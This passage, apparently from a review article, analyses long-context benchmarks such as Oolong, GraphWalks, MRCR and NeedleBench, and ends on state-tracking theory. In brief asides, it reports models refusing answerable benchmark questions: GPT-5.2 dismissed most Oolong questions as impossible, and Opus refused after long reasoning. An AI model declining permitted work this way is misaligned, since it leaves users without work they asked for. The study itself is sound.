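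Cao, Zou and Wang (2025), in *SYNC*, wrote three questions for each text, so that differences in scores between the questions couldn't come from the text. In one half of the benchmark, the text describes a network of 10 to 20 numbered nodes in sentences such as "There is a directed edge from Node 1 to Node 2". The filler between these sentences repeats that no node has an edge to itself, which the instructions already rule out. For the three questions, the model has to find the nodes that a given node leads to, the shortest path between two nodes, and the longest path anywhere in the network.

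| Question | GPT-4o, 32K | GPT-4o, 128K | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 32K | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected nodes | 94.7% | 96.0% | 100.0% | 88.0% |
| Shortest path | 77.3% | 70.7% | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Longest path | 9.3% | 2.7% | 37.3% | 26.7% |

GPT-4o's score depended far more on the question than on the length of the text. At 128K tokens, its scores on the easiest and hardest questions differed by 93 points, while quadrupling the text changed its score on any one question by less than 7 points.

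Density doesn't explain this gap, because all three questions are sparse. The longest path depends on every edge, but a 20-node network has only about 28 edges on average. These take up a few hundred tokens, or around 1% of even the shortest texts.

The errors suggest why the longest path was hard to find. At 64K tokens, 52% of GPT-4o's answers were real paths that were not the longest, and another 22% included an edge that didn't exist. On the shortest-path question, it never gave a real path that was too long. So in about half of all cases, GPT-4o had read the edges correctly but failed to search through all the combinations. It is unclear how much of that failure was due to the length of the text, because the shortest texts in the comparison had 32K tokens and there is no score for the same 28 sentences on a single page.

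The other half of the benchmark uses dictionaries between invented languages. Translating a phrase directly from one language to another takes one lookup per word. When no direct dictionary exists, the model has to go through the languages in between, so one lookup depends on the result of another. Going from 64K to 128K tokens lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy from 90.7% to 80.0% on direct translation, but from 80.7% to 27.3% on translation through other languages.

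In a third translation question, the model must find three words whose translations into all the languages begin with as many different letters as possible. None of the six largest models got more than 2% right at any length. Even a 50-entry dictionary contains 19,600 possible sets of three words, so the search is hard at any length. Scores near zero at every length can't show how length or density affects performance, though Cao and colleagues describe the question as a test of global understanding.

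### Finding one run, or making sure it is the longest

Changing the question can also make a model check much more text while the answer stays the same. The word lists of Jain and Velingker, introduced above for their decoys, each have about 26,000 random eight-letter strings, with exactly one run of five in alphabetical order. In the first version of the task, the model has to find the run of five. In the second, it has to find the longest alphabetical run without being told its length. The researchers built the lists for both versions in the same way, and the correct answer is always the run of five.

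| Task, with about 128K tokens of random strings | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the run of five | 97% | 62% | 43% |
| Find the longest run | 23% | 12% | 2% |
| Find the run of five among eight scattered decoys | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Find the run of five among eight decoys clustered near it | 98% | 70% | 64% |

A reader looking for a run of five can stop on finding it, on average halfway through the list, while a reader looking for the longest run has to continue to the end. This only doubles the reading, which is unlikely to explain a fall from 97% to 23% by itself. A random list of this size also contains nearly 700 alphabetical runs of four. These are plainly wrong when the task is to find a run of five, but when the task is to find the longest run, each could be the answer until the reader has checked the rest. Jain and Velingker point to the need to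 remember the best run so far.

The two versions are equally sparse, because the answer draws on the same five words. Only the amount of text to rule out grows.

#### The limit on written working

Models failed mainly because they ran out of output tokens. They could write at most 16,000 tokens, including their reasoning, and the list was about eight times that long. A model that tried to work through the words in writing would run out long before the end. When Jain and Velingker counted GPT-5.4's answers of up to 128,000 tokens, its score on the run of five rose from 62% to 92%. Its score on the longest run also rose sharply but stayed well below 92%. Scattered decoys were almost as damaging as before.

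Giving Opus more tokens didn't always help. The researchers took five questions on which it had run out of tokens and raised its limit to 64,000. On some it ran out again, and on others it wrote 50,000 to 60,000 tokens and then refused to answer. The scores in the table therefore reflect both how well a model can search a list and how few tokens it needs to do so.

#### One run or all of them

The comparison between asking for any matching run and asking for all of them is weaker evidence than the comparison with the longest run. These lists used a simpler condition, which can be checked one word at a time. Opus improved from 87% to 99% when the question changed to "all", but all its failures on the "any" question were refusals to answer, so the gain doesn't mean that the broader question was easier. GPT-5.4 hardly changed, from 95% to 93%, while Gemini fell from 93% to 59%. The prompt that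 Jain and Velingker print for the "all" question also still includes the instruction to find any one run, so unless that is a misprint, the models saw practically the same question twice.

#### More words in the same number of tokens

Texts with the same number of tokens can also contain different numbers of items to check. Jain and Velingker shortened the random strings so that 128K tokens held 60,000 words instead of 26,000. With 128,000 output tokens allowed, GPT-5.4's accuracy at finding the run of five fell from 92% to 10%.

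The answer was still five words long, but shorter words take fewer tokens, so density in tokens more than halved. A model that compares each word with the next must make 2.3 times as many comparisons. For tasks like this one, the number of items in the text may predict difficulty better than its length in tokens or its density.

#### Scattered and clustered decoys

The eight decoys make up about 0.2% of the list, but no model scored above 2% when they were scattered. Moving them close to the right answer raised accuracy above the level without decoys. Jain and Velingker suggest that a cluster of nearly sorted words stands out, so the model can find the region quickly and then compare the candidates. The scores above the no-decoy level support this, since decoys that only confused the model couldn't have helped it.

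The researchers repeated the test with word lists taken from real documents, where the runs were six to ten words long. Opus scored 61% without decoys, 49% with scattered decoys and 93% with clustered ones. GPT-5.4 scored 36%, 36% and 68% respectively. Clustering also raised scores in this test, but scattered decoys lowered them much less than they did among random strings.

Clustering the needed facts doesn't always help. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) placed ten facts in nine arrangements in texts that filled each model's context window. GPT-5-mini answered all ten literal questions correctly when the facts were concentrated at the two ends of the text, but none when most of them were bunched in the middle. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 did well in every arrangement. Because the bunched facts were also in the middle of the text, their position rather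 than the clustering could explain GPT-5-mini's failure. Each score also comes from a single text with ten questions.

### Kinship chains with no filler

The experiments so far all used sparse texts. The Ancestral Trace Challenge, a task in NeedleBench by Li and colleagues, has no filler. The text is a shuffled list of sentences about family relationships. In a three-sentence example, Wyatt James is the child of Maria Watson, Emily Barry is Maria Watson's paternal grandfather, and Joseph Taylor is Emily Barry's maternal grandfather. (Names are assigned regardless of gender.) The model has to name the oldest relative Wyatt James can trace back to, who is Joseph Taylor. Other questions ask for a particular ancestor or descendant, or for the number of generations between two people.

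The number of sentences doubles at each step from 2 to 512, and the length grows from about 400 tokens to 9,600. These texts are short for this field, but the scores still fall sharply.

| Model | 8 facts | 32 facts | 64 facts | 128 facts | 256 facts | 512 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.5% | 97.5% | 90.0% | 70.0% | 65.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.5% | 75.0% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
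| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 92.5% | 67.5% | 40.0% | 15.0% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| o3-mini | 97.5% | 82.5% | 30.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Li and colleagues present this as a test of dense text, which it is, but density is close to 100% in every column, so it can't be why scores fall from left to right. The number of facts, the length of the text and the number of dependent steps all increase together. Because the sentences are shuffled, the model also has to move back and forth through the text to find each next link. A list of 512 unrelated family facts with the question "How many of these people are mothers?" would be just as dense but wouldn't require following a chain.

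Compounding errors explain part of the fall in scores. If GPT-4.1 gets a chain of 64 facts right 62.5% of the time, it should get two such chains in a row right about 39% of the time, which is close to the 37.5% it scored on 128 facts. At 256 facts the same calculation gives 15%, but it scored 2.5%, so something other than compounding also lowers the score.

The researchers sampled about a tenth of the errors on the oldest-relative question. In 60.2% of them, the model had stopped early and written that the text held no further information. GPT-4.1 once followed the chain correctly for 11 steps to a woman called Eileen Green, then wrote that the text didn't name her parents or grandparents. Another sentence plainly named her paternal grandmother. The text was roughly a thousand tokens long, and its sentences all looked much alike.

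NeedleBench also includes a sparse version, in which two to five kinship sentences are placed in up to 128K tokens of filler. Qwen2.5-72B found isolated facts in texts of that length more than 99% of the time but answered only 43.9% of the kinship questions. Without filler, it scored 92.5% with two facts and 62.5% with four. Gemma-3-27B showed the same pattern, scoring 48.0% with filler and, without it, 82.5% with two facts and 70.0% with four. The comparison is rough because the two sets of questions aren't identical, but for a similar number of kinship facts, the denser text was easier, probably because it was much shorter.

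### Oolong: counting things that the text doesn't label

The Ancestral Trace Challenge makes each step depend on the last. *OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) is instead a dense benchmark made of items that a reader can judge one at a time. The difficulty is in judging hundreds or thousands of them and combining the results.

#### How the synthetic half works

1. The researchers collected ten datasets of short texts that people had already sorted into two to ten categories, such as news items by topic or film reviews by whether they are positive. They set two aside for development and used eight for the test.
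2. To remove mislabelled and unusually hard items, they had two fairly weak models, GPT-4.1 nano and Llama 4 Maverick, label everything. They dropped an item only if both models got it wrong, which never removed more than 0.635% of a dataset.
3. For each test text, they drew a random mix of categories, so that a model can't guess the answer from the usual proportions. They then picked items to match the mix until the text reached about 95% of the target length.
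4. They gave every item a date and a user number, and left the category out.
5. They wrote 25 questions about each text, which gives 400 questions for every length from 1K to 4M tokens.

A text of 128K tokens holds roughly 330 film reviews or 2,500 app reviews. The simplest questions ask which category is most common, or how many items a category contains. Others restrict the count to certain users, or ask how the mix of categories changed after a date or from one year to the next. To answer a question about the whole text, the model has to classify every item and count the items in each category. A question about a few users depends on a smaller share of the items, but the model has to find them first.

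An answer that is a category, a date, a user or a comparison has to match exactly. Numbers earn partial credit. If the correct count is $y$ and the model answers $\hat{y}$, the score is

$$0.75^{|y - \hat{y}|}$$

so a count that is off by one earns 75% and a count that is off by ten earns about 6%.

Under this rule, the same percentage error is penalized more heavily as the text grows. If half of the news items, which average 90 tokens, are about sport, there are about 43 sports items at 8K tokens and 690 at 128K. A count that is 2% too high is off by about one at 8K and earns 75%, while at 128K it is off by about 14 and earns less than 2%. Part of any decline with length on the counting questions therefore comes from the scoring.

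#### The real half

The other half of Oolong uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which actors play Dungeons & Dragons. One episode is about 55K tokens, and the longest inputs join 24 episodes for a total of 1.3 million. Fans had recorded every dice roll and spell by hand, and Bertsch and colleagues took the correct answers from those records. Typical questions are how many rolls an episode contains and which type of roll is most common.

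This half is less dense than the synthetic one, since players also chat and discuss the rules. It is also harder to split into independent items, because players may return to the same spell several times or revise an event later. To test whether models had memorised the fans' statistics, the researchers asked three models 100 questions, giving the episode number but no transcript. In the best single run, a model answered six correctly.

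#### Scores

| Model | Synthetic, 8K | Synthetic, 32K | Synthetic, 128K | Real, 55K | Real, 175K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9% | 81.9% | 62.4% | 64.7% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5 | 85.6% | 76.1% | 46.4% | 58.7% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1% | 56.8% | 25.1% | 60.0% | 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4% | 55.7% | 48.0% | 50.6% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8% | 47.3% | 23.1% | 45.7% | 25.4% |
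| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.9% | 12.9% | 11.9% | 47.9% | 20.8% |

The newest models Bertsch and colleagues tested are Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 4 31B, so current models may well do better than the table shows. Gemma 4 31B scored 79.3% at 8K tokens and 53.5% at 64K, the longest synthetic texts for which it has a score.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could clearly do this kind of task at 8K tokens, but they lost 39 and 29 points when the same kind of text became 16 times as long. Density doesn't explain the loss, because the synthetic texts contain no filler at any length. The number of items to judge and count, the length itself and the stricter scoring are all possible explanations.

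#### Where the errors come from

Most of the difficulty was in selecting and counting items, rather than in categorizing them. The researchers tested this by printing the correct category next to every item, so that four models had only to find the relevant lines and count them. Scores rose by 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gain wasn't consistently larger in longer texts, even though small categorization errors add up over a thousand items.

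Much of the decline came from models that gave no answer. DeepSeek-R1 tried to label each item in writing before working out which ones mattered, and 56.3% of the responses the researchers examined never reached an answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro used up its output limit on 64% of the synthetic questions at 256K tokens, and Gemini 3 Pro did so on 45%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate dropped to 11.8% at 512K, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify.

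At 256K tokens, GPT-5.2 scored lower overall than GPT-5 because it refused most of the questions. It attempted only 32% and dismissed the others as impossible or impractical, whereas GPT-5 attempted 83%. On the questions each model attempted, GPT-5.2 was right 52.8% of the time and GPT-5 44.5%, though GPT-5.2 may have picked the easier questions to answer.

GPT-5-nano did better on short texts with its high reasoning setting than with its low one, but the two settings differed little beyond 64K tokens. The working a model must write out to count items grows with the text, so it will eventually exceed any fixed output limit.

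#### Comparing the two halves

At similar lengths, the two halves were about equally hard for the strongest models, although the synthetic half is denser. GPT-5 scored 46.4% on synthetic texts of 128K tokens and 45.7% on transcripts of 118K. Gemini 3 Pro scored 62.4% on the synthetic texts and 55.0% on the transcripts. If density were the main source of difficulty, the transcripts should have been easier, but they also contain events that are harder to recognise and count, which may cancel out any advantage from lower density.

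DeepSeek-R1 scored 47.9% on single episodes of about 55K tokens but 13.2%, worse than random guessing, on synthetic texts of 64K. A model that writes out a judgement for every item can handle a few dozen dice rolls in an episode, but it runs out of room when every line of the text is an item.

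## Experiments that make the model move back and forth through the text

The reviews in an Oolong text add up to the same count in any order. Other benchmarks use much less of the text, but order matters, either in the text or in the answer. Their designers often describe them as forcing a model to jump around the text, though a single reading is enough for several of them.

### Needles with a required order

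For *Sequential-NIAH*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2025) hid several related facts in one text and had models list them in the right order. The benchmark has 14,000 samples in English and Chinese, 2,000 of them for testing, and the texts are 8K to 128K tokens long. Some of the facts are invented events with dates, 3 to 15 per question. Others are real events from databases that record how the relationship between two parties changed over time. The rest are answers with a logical order, like the steps of a recipe.

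To hide $k$ facts, a script cuts a real document at random full stops into $k + 1$ pieces, shuffles the facts and puts one into each gap. The model has to return all the facts in the correct order and add nothing. Yu and colleagues trained a separate model to grade the replies, and it judged 99.49% of their synthetic test answers correctly.

Gemini 1.5 Pro scored highest of the six models, at 63.15%, followed by Qwen2.5-72B at 51.10%. GPT-4o scored lowest. Every model became less accurate as the number of facts rose. Most also became less accurate as the texts got longer, but Gemini and Qwen stayed fairly stable.

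Despite the benchmark's name, a model can solve it without going back and forth through the text, by collecting the dated events in one pass and then sorting them. The script changes only the order in which the events appear, so the correct answer, which depends on the dates, stays the same.

Yu and colleagues tested the effect of arrangement on 200 samples, making three altered copies of each for every kind of change. Average accuracy hardly changed. Gemini scored 62.5% on the originals and 64.1% when copies with swapped facts were included. Individual results were much less stable. With swapped facts, Gemini was consistently right or consistently wrong on only 47.5% of samples. But that figure was only 56.5% even when each fact moved by no more than two sentences and the order stayed the same. Most of the instability therefore has little to do with order. Because all the versions were shuffled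 to begin with, and none listed the facts in their proper order, we can't tell how much of the difficulty comes from sorting.

### Chains that run forwards or backwards

Roberts, Han and Albanie (2024), in *Needle Threading*, varied the direction in which the model has to move through the text. Their texts are lists of key-value pairs of random identifiers, like those in *Lost in the Middle*. In a thread, the value in one pair is the key of another, whose value is the key of a third, and so on. The model gets the first key and has to return the last value. Each next pair is further down the list in a forward thread and further up in a backward thread. The threads had 2 to 25 steps, and the lists ran from about 1K to 630K tokens.

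All of the 17 models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed forward threads much better than backward ones. The researchers repeated the test in ordinary prose, hiding chains of invented events ("Event A and then Event B") in Gibbon's history of the Roman Empire. In this version, the models followed almost no backward chains correctly.

A reader with a small memory would also find forward chains easier if it knew the starting key before reading the list, but these prompts gave the key afterwards. Transformer theory doesn't predict that forward chains are easier either, since the $k$-hop task always moves backwards and small Transformers learned it. A plausible explanation is that models learned to follow text forwards in training, since stories and instructions usually put what comes next further down the page.

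Chains were also far harder than single lookups. Roberts and colleagues defined a model's effective length as the longest text at which it was still 75% accurate. GPT-4o's effective length was about 214,000 characters, its full limit, when it looked up one key, but only 7,000 when it followed a five-step thread. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 169,000 for one key and 4,000 for a five-step thread, and no other model reached 75% on five-step threads at any length. The prompt told models to write only the final value, so they had to follow the chain without writing down the links. A reasoning model can write them down, so these results are a poor guide to current models.

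Following several threads at once reduced accuracy much less than following a longer thread. In a list of 20K tokens, Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 25 three-step threads as accurately as a few, while the accuracy of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro declined gradually as threads were added. This fits the theory that dependent lookups are harder for a Transformer than parallel ones. But the result held only for the random identifiers, and following several threads was much harder with the Roman events.

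### MRCR: the second poem about tapirs

Multi-round co-reference resolution, or MRCR, first appeared in Google's 2024 report on Gemini 1.5 and then in the benchmark Michelangelo. The text is a long conversation in which a user requests poems, essays and other short pieces on various topics. At the end, the model has to reproduce the piece that matches one of those requests.

In April 2025, OpenAI released its own version, which it describes in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*. A sample works like this:

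1. A synthetic conversation contains many requests for short pieces, such as a blog post about rocks.
2. One request, for example for a poem about tapirs, occurs two, four or eight times, each time with a different poem as the reply.
3. Other requests are distractors that differ in one respect, such as a short story about tapirs or a poem about frogs.
4. The final message asks for one of the identical requests by number, such as the second poem about tapirs, and tells the model to put a random string of characters in front.

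A reply without the random string scores zero, as Mai and Attia explain. Otherwise a standard Python function compares the reply with the correct text and returns

$$\frac{2M}{T}$$

where $M$ is the number of characters that match in sequence and $T$ is the total number of characters in the two texts. An exact copy scores 1. A model that returns the third poem when it should return the second still gets some credit, because two poems about tapirs have some wording in common.

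MRCR is sparse, since the answer depends on one poem and a few requests. It is also order-sensitive, because swapping the second and third poems changes the answer. A reader who knows the request in advance only needs to count the tapir poems and copy the right one.

### GraphWalks, worked by hand

OpenAI released GraphWalks at the same time. Its text is a list of one-way connections, or edges, between nodes whose names are random hexadecimal strings. One kind of question requires a breadth-first search, in which the model starts at a given node, follows edges outwards and returns all the nodes at a certain distance. The other kind requires the model to find a node's parents, the nodes with an edge leading to it.

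Here is a small example with letters for names:

1. D → G
2. C → E
3. F → D
4. A → C
5. B → D
6. H → F
7. A → B
8. C → D

Suppose the question is which nodes are two steps from A. Lines 4 and 7 lead from A to C and B. From C and B, lines 2, 5 and 8 lead to E and D, with two of those lines leading to D, so the answer is D and E. At three steps, the answer is G, from line 1.

To find the parents of D, a reader looks for every line that ends in D. Lines 3, 5 and 8 do, so the parents are F, B and C.

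Since the answer is a set, developers usually score it by overlap, with a measure called F1. If $P$ is the set the model returns and $C$ the correct set,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|P \cap C|}{|P| + |C|}$$

A model that misread the first question as "within two steps" would return B, C, D and E. Two of those four nodes are correct, so its F1 would be 4/6, or 67%. It would score zero under exact match, a stricter measure that some researchers also report.

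### Is one reading enough?

OpenAI argued that a model, or even a person, could in theory solve an MRCR problem by reading through the text once, whereas GraphWalks "cannot be solved sequentially". Jain and Velingker repeat the claim about GraphWalks, but it is only partly right.

The parent questions need just one pass. A reader who wants the parents of D checks whether each line ends with D and, if it does, writes down the node at the start. The order of the lines doesn't matter, and the memory needed grows only with the number of parents.

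The number of passes a search question needs depends on how much the reader can remember. A reader who remembers only the nodes found so far needs up to one pass per step. In the example, the first pass finds B and C, the second D and E, and the third G. A reader who memorises all eight edges needs only one pass and can do the rest of the search from memory. In a real GraphWalks list, that means memorising practically the whole text. People can't do that, but a Transformer keeps the whole text available, so the difficulty for it comes from the dependent steps, not the number of passes.

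Even for MRCR, a small memory is enough only if the reader knows the question before reading the text, and in both tests the question comes at the end.

The first scores don't support the argument either. If needing several passes were the main difficulty, search questions should be harder than parent questions on lists of the same length. OpenAI reported scores on both for eight models on texts below 128K tokens, and six did better on the search questions. GPT-4.1 scored 61.7% on search questions and 58.0% on parent questions, and the reasoning model o1 scored 62.0% and 50.9%. Above 128K tokens, GPT-4.1 dropped to 19.0% on search questions and 25.0% on parent questions, so the parent questions were slightly easier for it at that length.

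The direction of the lookup may be one reason. To follow an edge forwards, a model finds an earlier copy of a name and reads what comes after it, which language models learn to do well. To find a parent, it has to read what comes before the name. Many searches may also have been shallow, which would make them easier.

### Deeper searches need more of the text

A deeper search needs more dependent steps, but it also needs more edges. In the eight-line example, the answer draws on two lines at one step, five at two steps and six at three. The growth is much steeper in a large graph. Take a hypothetical random graph with 5,000 nodes and two edges leading out of each, or 10,000 lines:

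| Steps from the start | Edges needed (approx.) | Share of the list | Nodes in the answer (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.02% | 2 |
| 3 | 14 | 0.14% | 8 |
| 5 | 62 | 0.6% | 32 |
| 8 | 490 | 5% | 220 |
| 10 | 1,700 | 17% | 590 |

These are expected values. The number of edges nearly doubles with every step until the search starts reaching nodes it has already visited.

Real GraphWalks questions cover much the same range of depths. In *Trace as State*, Zou and Tang (2026) used 100 search questions of one to ten steps on texts of about 256K tokens. They point out that difficulty also depends on how many nodes the search reaches at each step and whether it runs out of edges early, so depth alone doesn't determine what share of the text matters.

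GraphWalks varies density and order together, so when a model does worse on deeper searches, the cause could be the extra dependent steps, the higher density or the longer answer. Different graphs could separate the effects of density and order. Following a single chain of ten edges requires ten dependent steps but uses almost none of the text, while listing the neighbors of a node with 1,000 outgoing edges requires one step but uses 1,000 lines.

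The relevant information for the parent questions stays sparse. Most of the 100 parent questions that Zou and Tang used had between one and five parents, and 13 had none. The reader still has to check all the other lines to be sure that no parent is missing, as in Jain and Velingker's search for the longest alphabetical run.

### Scores published in 2026

Developers now report much higher scores on both tests, usually for different models.

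| Test and length | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR v2, eight identical requests, 256K–512K | 100.0% | 91.5% | – | – |
| MRCR v2, eight identical requests, 512K–1M | 96.3% | 73.8% | – | – |
| GraphWalks search, 256K | – | – | 91.1% | 85.9% |
| GraphWalks search, 1M | – | – | 79.4% | 68.1% |
| GraphWalks parents, 1M | – | – | 97.5% | 83.3% |

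The MRCR scores are from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model. They use a revised version of the test, and each is the model's best score across reasoning efforts. The announcement's long-context section lists only MRCR, not GraphWalks. OpenAI has since made GPT-6.2 Astra its frontier model, according to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

The GraphWalks scores are F1 values from Anthropic's system card, as reproduced by Agentpedia, a site for developers. According to another site, jc-aiwiki, Mythos 5 was run at maximum reasoning effort and its scores were averaged over five trials. Anthropic has since released newer models, which may score higher.

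For comparison, GPT-4.1 scored 46.3% at one million tokens in April 2025 on a version of MRCR with only two identical requests. It scored 19.0% on GraphWalks searches above 128K tokens. For those searches, the tracker LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k* lists 45.4% for GPT-5.5, 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 80.0% for Claude Mythos Preview. That category mixes lengths, so the 80.0% doesn't mean that Mythos Preview matches Mythos 5 at one million tokens.

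The strongest model therefore has little room to improve on eight-request MRCR, even near a million tokens, but still has some on GraphWalks searches. Mythos 5 also scored higher on parent questions at 1M tokens than on searches at 256K, so the kind of question affected its score more than a fourfold difference in length. Opus 4.8 scored about the same on these two tests. Unlike the models of early 2025, both models scored clearly higher on parent questions than on searches at the same length, as expected if the remaining difficulty lies in dependent steps.

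#### The same models on both tests

No model in the developers' table has scores on both GraphWalks and MRCR, so the table can't show whether GraphWalks is harder. Zou and Tang ran three reasoning models on both tests with texts from the 256K group and counted exact matches. Qwen 3.7 Max answered 79.8% of the MRCR questions correctly, compared with about 60% of both kinds of GraphWalks question. DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview also scored higher on MRCR, with 53.8% against about 30% on GraphWalks. GLM-5.2 did better on GraphWalks, with 55.8% on searches and 66.4% on parents, against 40.2% on MRCR. Some providers' content filters blocked MRCR prompts, and Zou and Tang scored those as failures, which may have lowered some of the MRCR results.

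The same runs show how much MRCR's partial credit can affect a score. DeepSeek scores 53.8% when only exact copies count and 78.5% under the usual similarity score, while Qwen gains only 3.3 points from the same change.

### Putting the reasoning before the text

In both tests, as in the identifier lookup in *Lost in the Middle*, a question placed after the text can't affect how a Transformer processes that text. Zou and Tang tested whether models do better when useful information comes before the text.

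They start from a calculation about a reader who sees each line once. Suppose a box is on one of four shelves, and each line of a log either swaps the contents of two shelves or moves everything from one shelf to another. A reader who knows the starting shelf has to remember only where the box is now, which takes 2 bits. A reader who learns the starting shelf at the end has to remember where the box would have ended up from each of the four shelves. There are $4^4 = 256$ possible combinations, so this takes 8 bits. In the worst case, with $n$ possible starting states, the two readers need

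$$\log_2 n \quad \text{and} \quad n \log_2 n$$

bits. For 1,000 states, that is about 10 bits against nearly 10,000.

Zou and Tang use the result only as a motivation, since a Transformer isn't short of memory in this way.

#### The experiment

Zou and Tang first had each model answer every question five times. They then cut each of the five reasoning traces to its first 50,000 characters and gave them to the same model in a fresh attempt. The traces came either before or after the long text, and the question always came last, so only the order of the material differed between the two prompts.

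The models did better with the traces first in 26 of 27 comparisons across GraphWalks, MRCR and questions about a long novel. Some of these differences are too small to mean much, such as the gains of one or two points on the novel, which were measured on only 20 questions. The largest gains were on GraphWalks parent questions, where moving the traces from after the list to before it raised exact matches from 43.0% to 81.8% for DeepSeek, from 71.0% to 96.4% for Qwen and from 83.2% to 100% for GLM. On the search questions, DeepSeek gained 17 points, but Qwen and GLM gained only 3.4 each. On MRCR, GLM improved from 40.0% to 61.2% in the 256K group.

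For DeepSeek on GraphWalks, Zou and Tang tried several other prompts:

| Order of the prompt | Search, exact match | Parents, exact match |
|---|---|---|
| List, question | 31.6% | 29.2% |
| Question, list, question | 33.4% | 53.0% |
| List, question, list, question | 49.0% | 50.0% |
| Earlier answers, list, question | 35.4% | 45.4% |
| Traces from other problems, list, question | 22.4% | 14.2% |
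| Traces, question (no list) | 46.2% | 43.8% |
| List, traces, question | 41.8% | 43.0% |
| Traces, list, question | 58.8% | 81.8% |

DeepSeek did better with the traces alone than with the list alone, so the traces clearly contain much of the solution. When the traces came after the list, it did no better than with the traces alone, perhaps because it just relied on its earlier reasoning. When the traces came first, it also made good use of the list, and it beat the 50.0% that an ideal judge would have scored on both kinds of question by picking the best of the five original answers.

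Two other differences between the prompts could account for part of the gain. When the traces come after the list, they separate it from the question by up to 250,000 characters. Distance can't explain the whole gain, because most of the other prompts also keep the list next to the question, and the models still score much lower on them. The amount of new reasoning also varied. GLM wrote about 80% more tokens on GraphWalks when the traces came first, which may have helped it, but DeepSeek wrote about 20% fewer and still had the largest gains.

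#### What knowing the question changes

Adding the question at the start, with no traces, raised DeepSeek's score on the parent questions from 29.2% to 53.0%. This would be expected of a task that needs only one pass, because a model that has the target node from the start can recognise each relevant line as it reads. The same change added less than two points on the search questions. Those questions include only the starting node, so the model still lacks the names of the nodes that will matter at the second or third step, which the traces can supply.

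The search result is less certain than it looks, because 160 of the 500 search answers in this condition reached, or may have reached, the output limit, and Zou and Tang scored them all as zero. Only 21 of the parent answers had the same problem. Some of those 160 answers might have been right with a higher limit, so knowing the question first may help with searches more than the scores suggest.

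## Experiments on tracking changes through a long text

In a GraphWalks search, the model has to work out which line to read next. A log of changes is simpler in that respect, because the next step is always the next line. The difficulty is in carrying a result from line to line. This is state tracking, which means computing a final state from a starting state and a long series of changes, as with the swapped boxes in the warehouse log. How hard this is depends on both the number of changes and the kind of change each line makes.

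### Four kinds of change

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal, 2026) sorts state-tracking problems into four levels and introduces StateBench, a benchmark with items at each level.

| Level | Example | Name in algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Write once | `let x = 4` | r-trivial |
| Overwrite | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | aperiodic |
| Self-reference | `x = x + 5` | soluble |
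| Swap | `(x, y) = (y, x)` | general finite |

Each level also allows the kinds of change in the rows above it.

The algebra treats changes as objects that combine. Two changes in a row amount to one combined change, and one special change does nothing. Mathematicians call a collection with these properties a monoid. To track a state is to combine a long row of changes into one, and the levels differ in how the changes combine:

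- With write-once changes, there is no way back. Once a change has had an effect, nothing later can undo it.
- With overwriting, a later line can set x back to 4, but repeating the same change eventually has no further effect. Setting x to 2 twice is the same as doing it once.
- With self-reference, repetition can go round in a circle. If values wrap around after 99, adding 5 twenty times brings x back to where it started.
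- With swaps, the order of the changes can matter in ways that no combination of simple counters can reproduce.

This ranking is based on a theorem that Krohn and Rhodes published in 1965. It shows how to build every finite monoid from a few basic parts, each feeding into the next, loosely like building whole numbers by multiplying primes. The parts are a switch that can be set once, a switch that can be set repeatedly, a counter that wraps around after a prime number of steps, and certain groups of rearrangements that can't be broken down further. A problem's level in the ranking depends on the hardest part it needs.

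The smallest of those unbreakable groups involves five items. Rearrangements of four or fewer items break down into counters, so strictly speaking they belong to the self-reference level. StateBench's swap questions have 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables, so only those with 8 or 16 need the top level.

### What models can represent

Petty and colleagues count a model as able to represent a problem if one fixed set of weights gives the right answer at every length. They combined earlier results with new proofs to place Transformers and a recurrent design called Gated DeltaNet on the four levels.

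Gated DeltaNet keeps a table of numbers, $S$, and updates it at every token:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top$$

Here $k_t$ selects a slot in the table, $v_t$ is the new content, $\beta_t$ is the strength of the change, and $\alpha_t$ lets the whole table fade. With $\beta_t = 1$, the bracket empties the slot and the last term fills it, which is an overwrite. If $\beta_t$ can go up to 2, the same formula can make a swap. Take $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, which points from one slot to another:

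$$I - 2kk^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying by this matrix exchanges the contents of the two slots.

| Level | Transformer | Gated DeltaNet, β up to 1 | Gated DeltaNet, β up to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write once | Yes, even at low numerical precision | Yes | Yes |
| Overwrite | Only in part, unless precision grows with the text | Yes | Yes |
| Self-reference | Yes, with idealised attention and growing precision | At least in part | Yes |
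| Swap | No, if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ | Unknown | Yes |

Earlier work had concluded that the version with β up to 1 couldn't tell whether the number of tokens was odd or even. Petty and colleagues used rounding to overcome this limit. If every product is rounded to the nearest 25th, the stored pair can alternate between (9/25, 8/25) and (10/25, 7/25) at each token.

#### The part that rests on a conjecture

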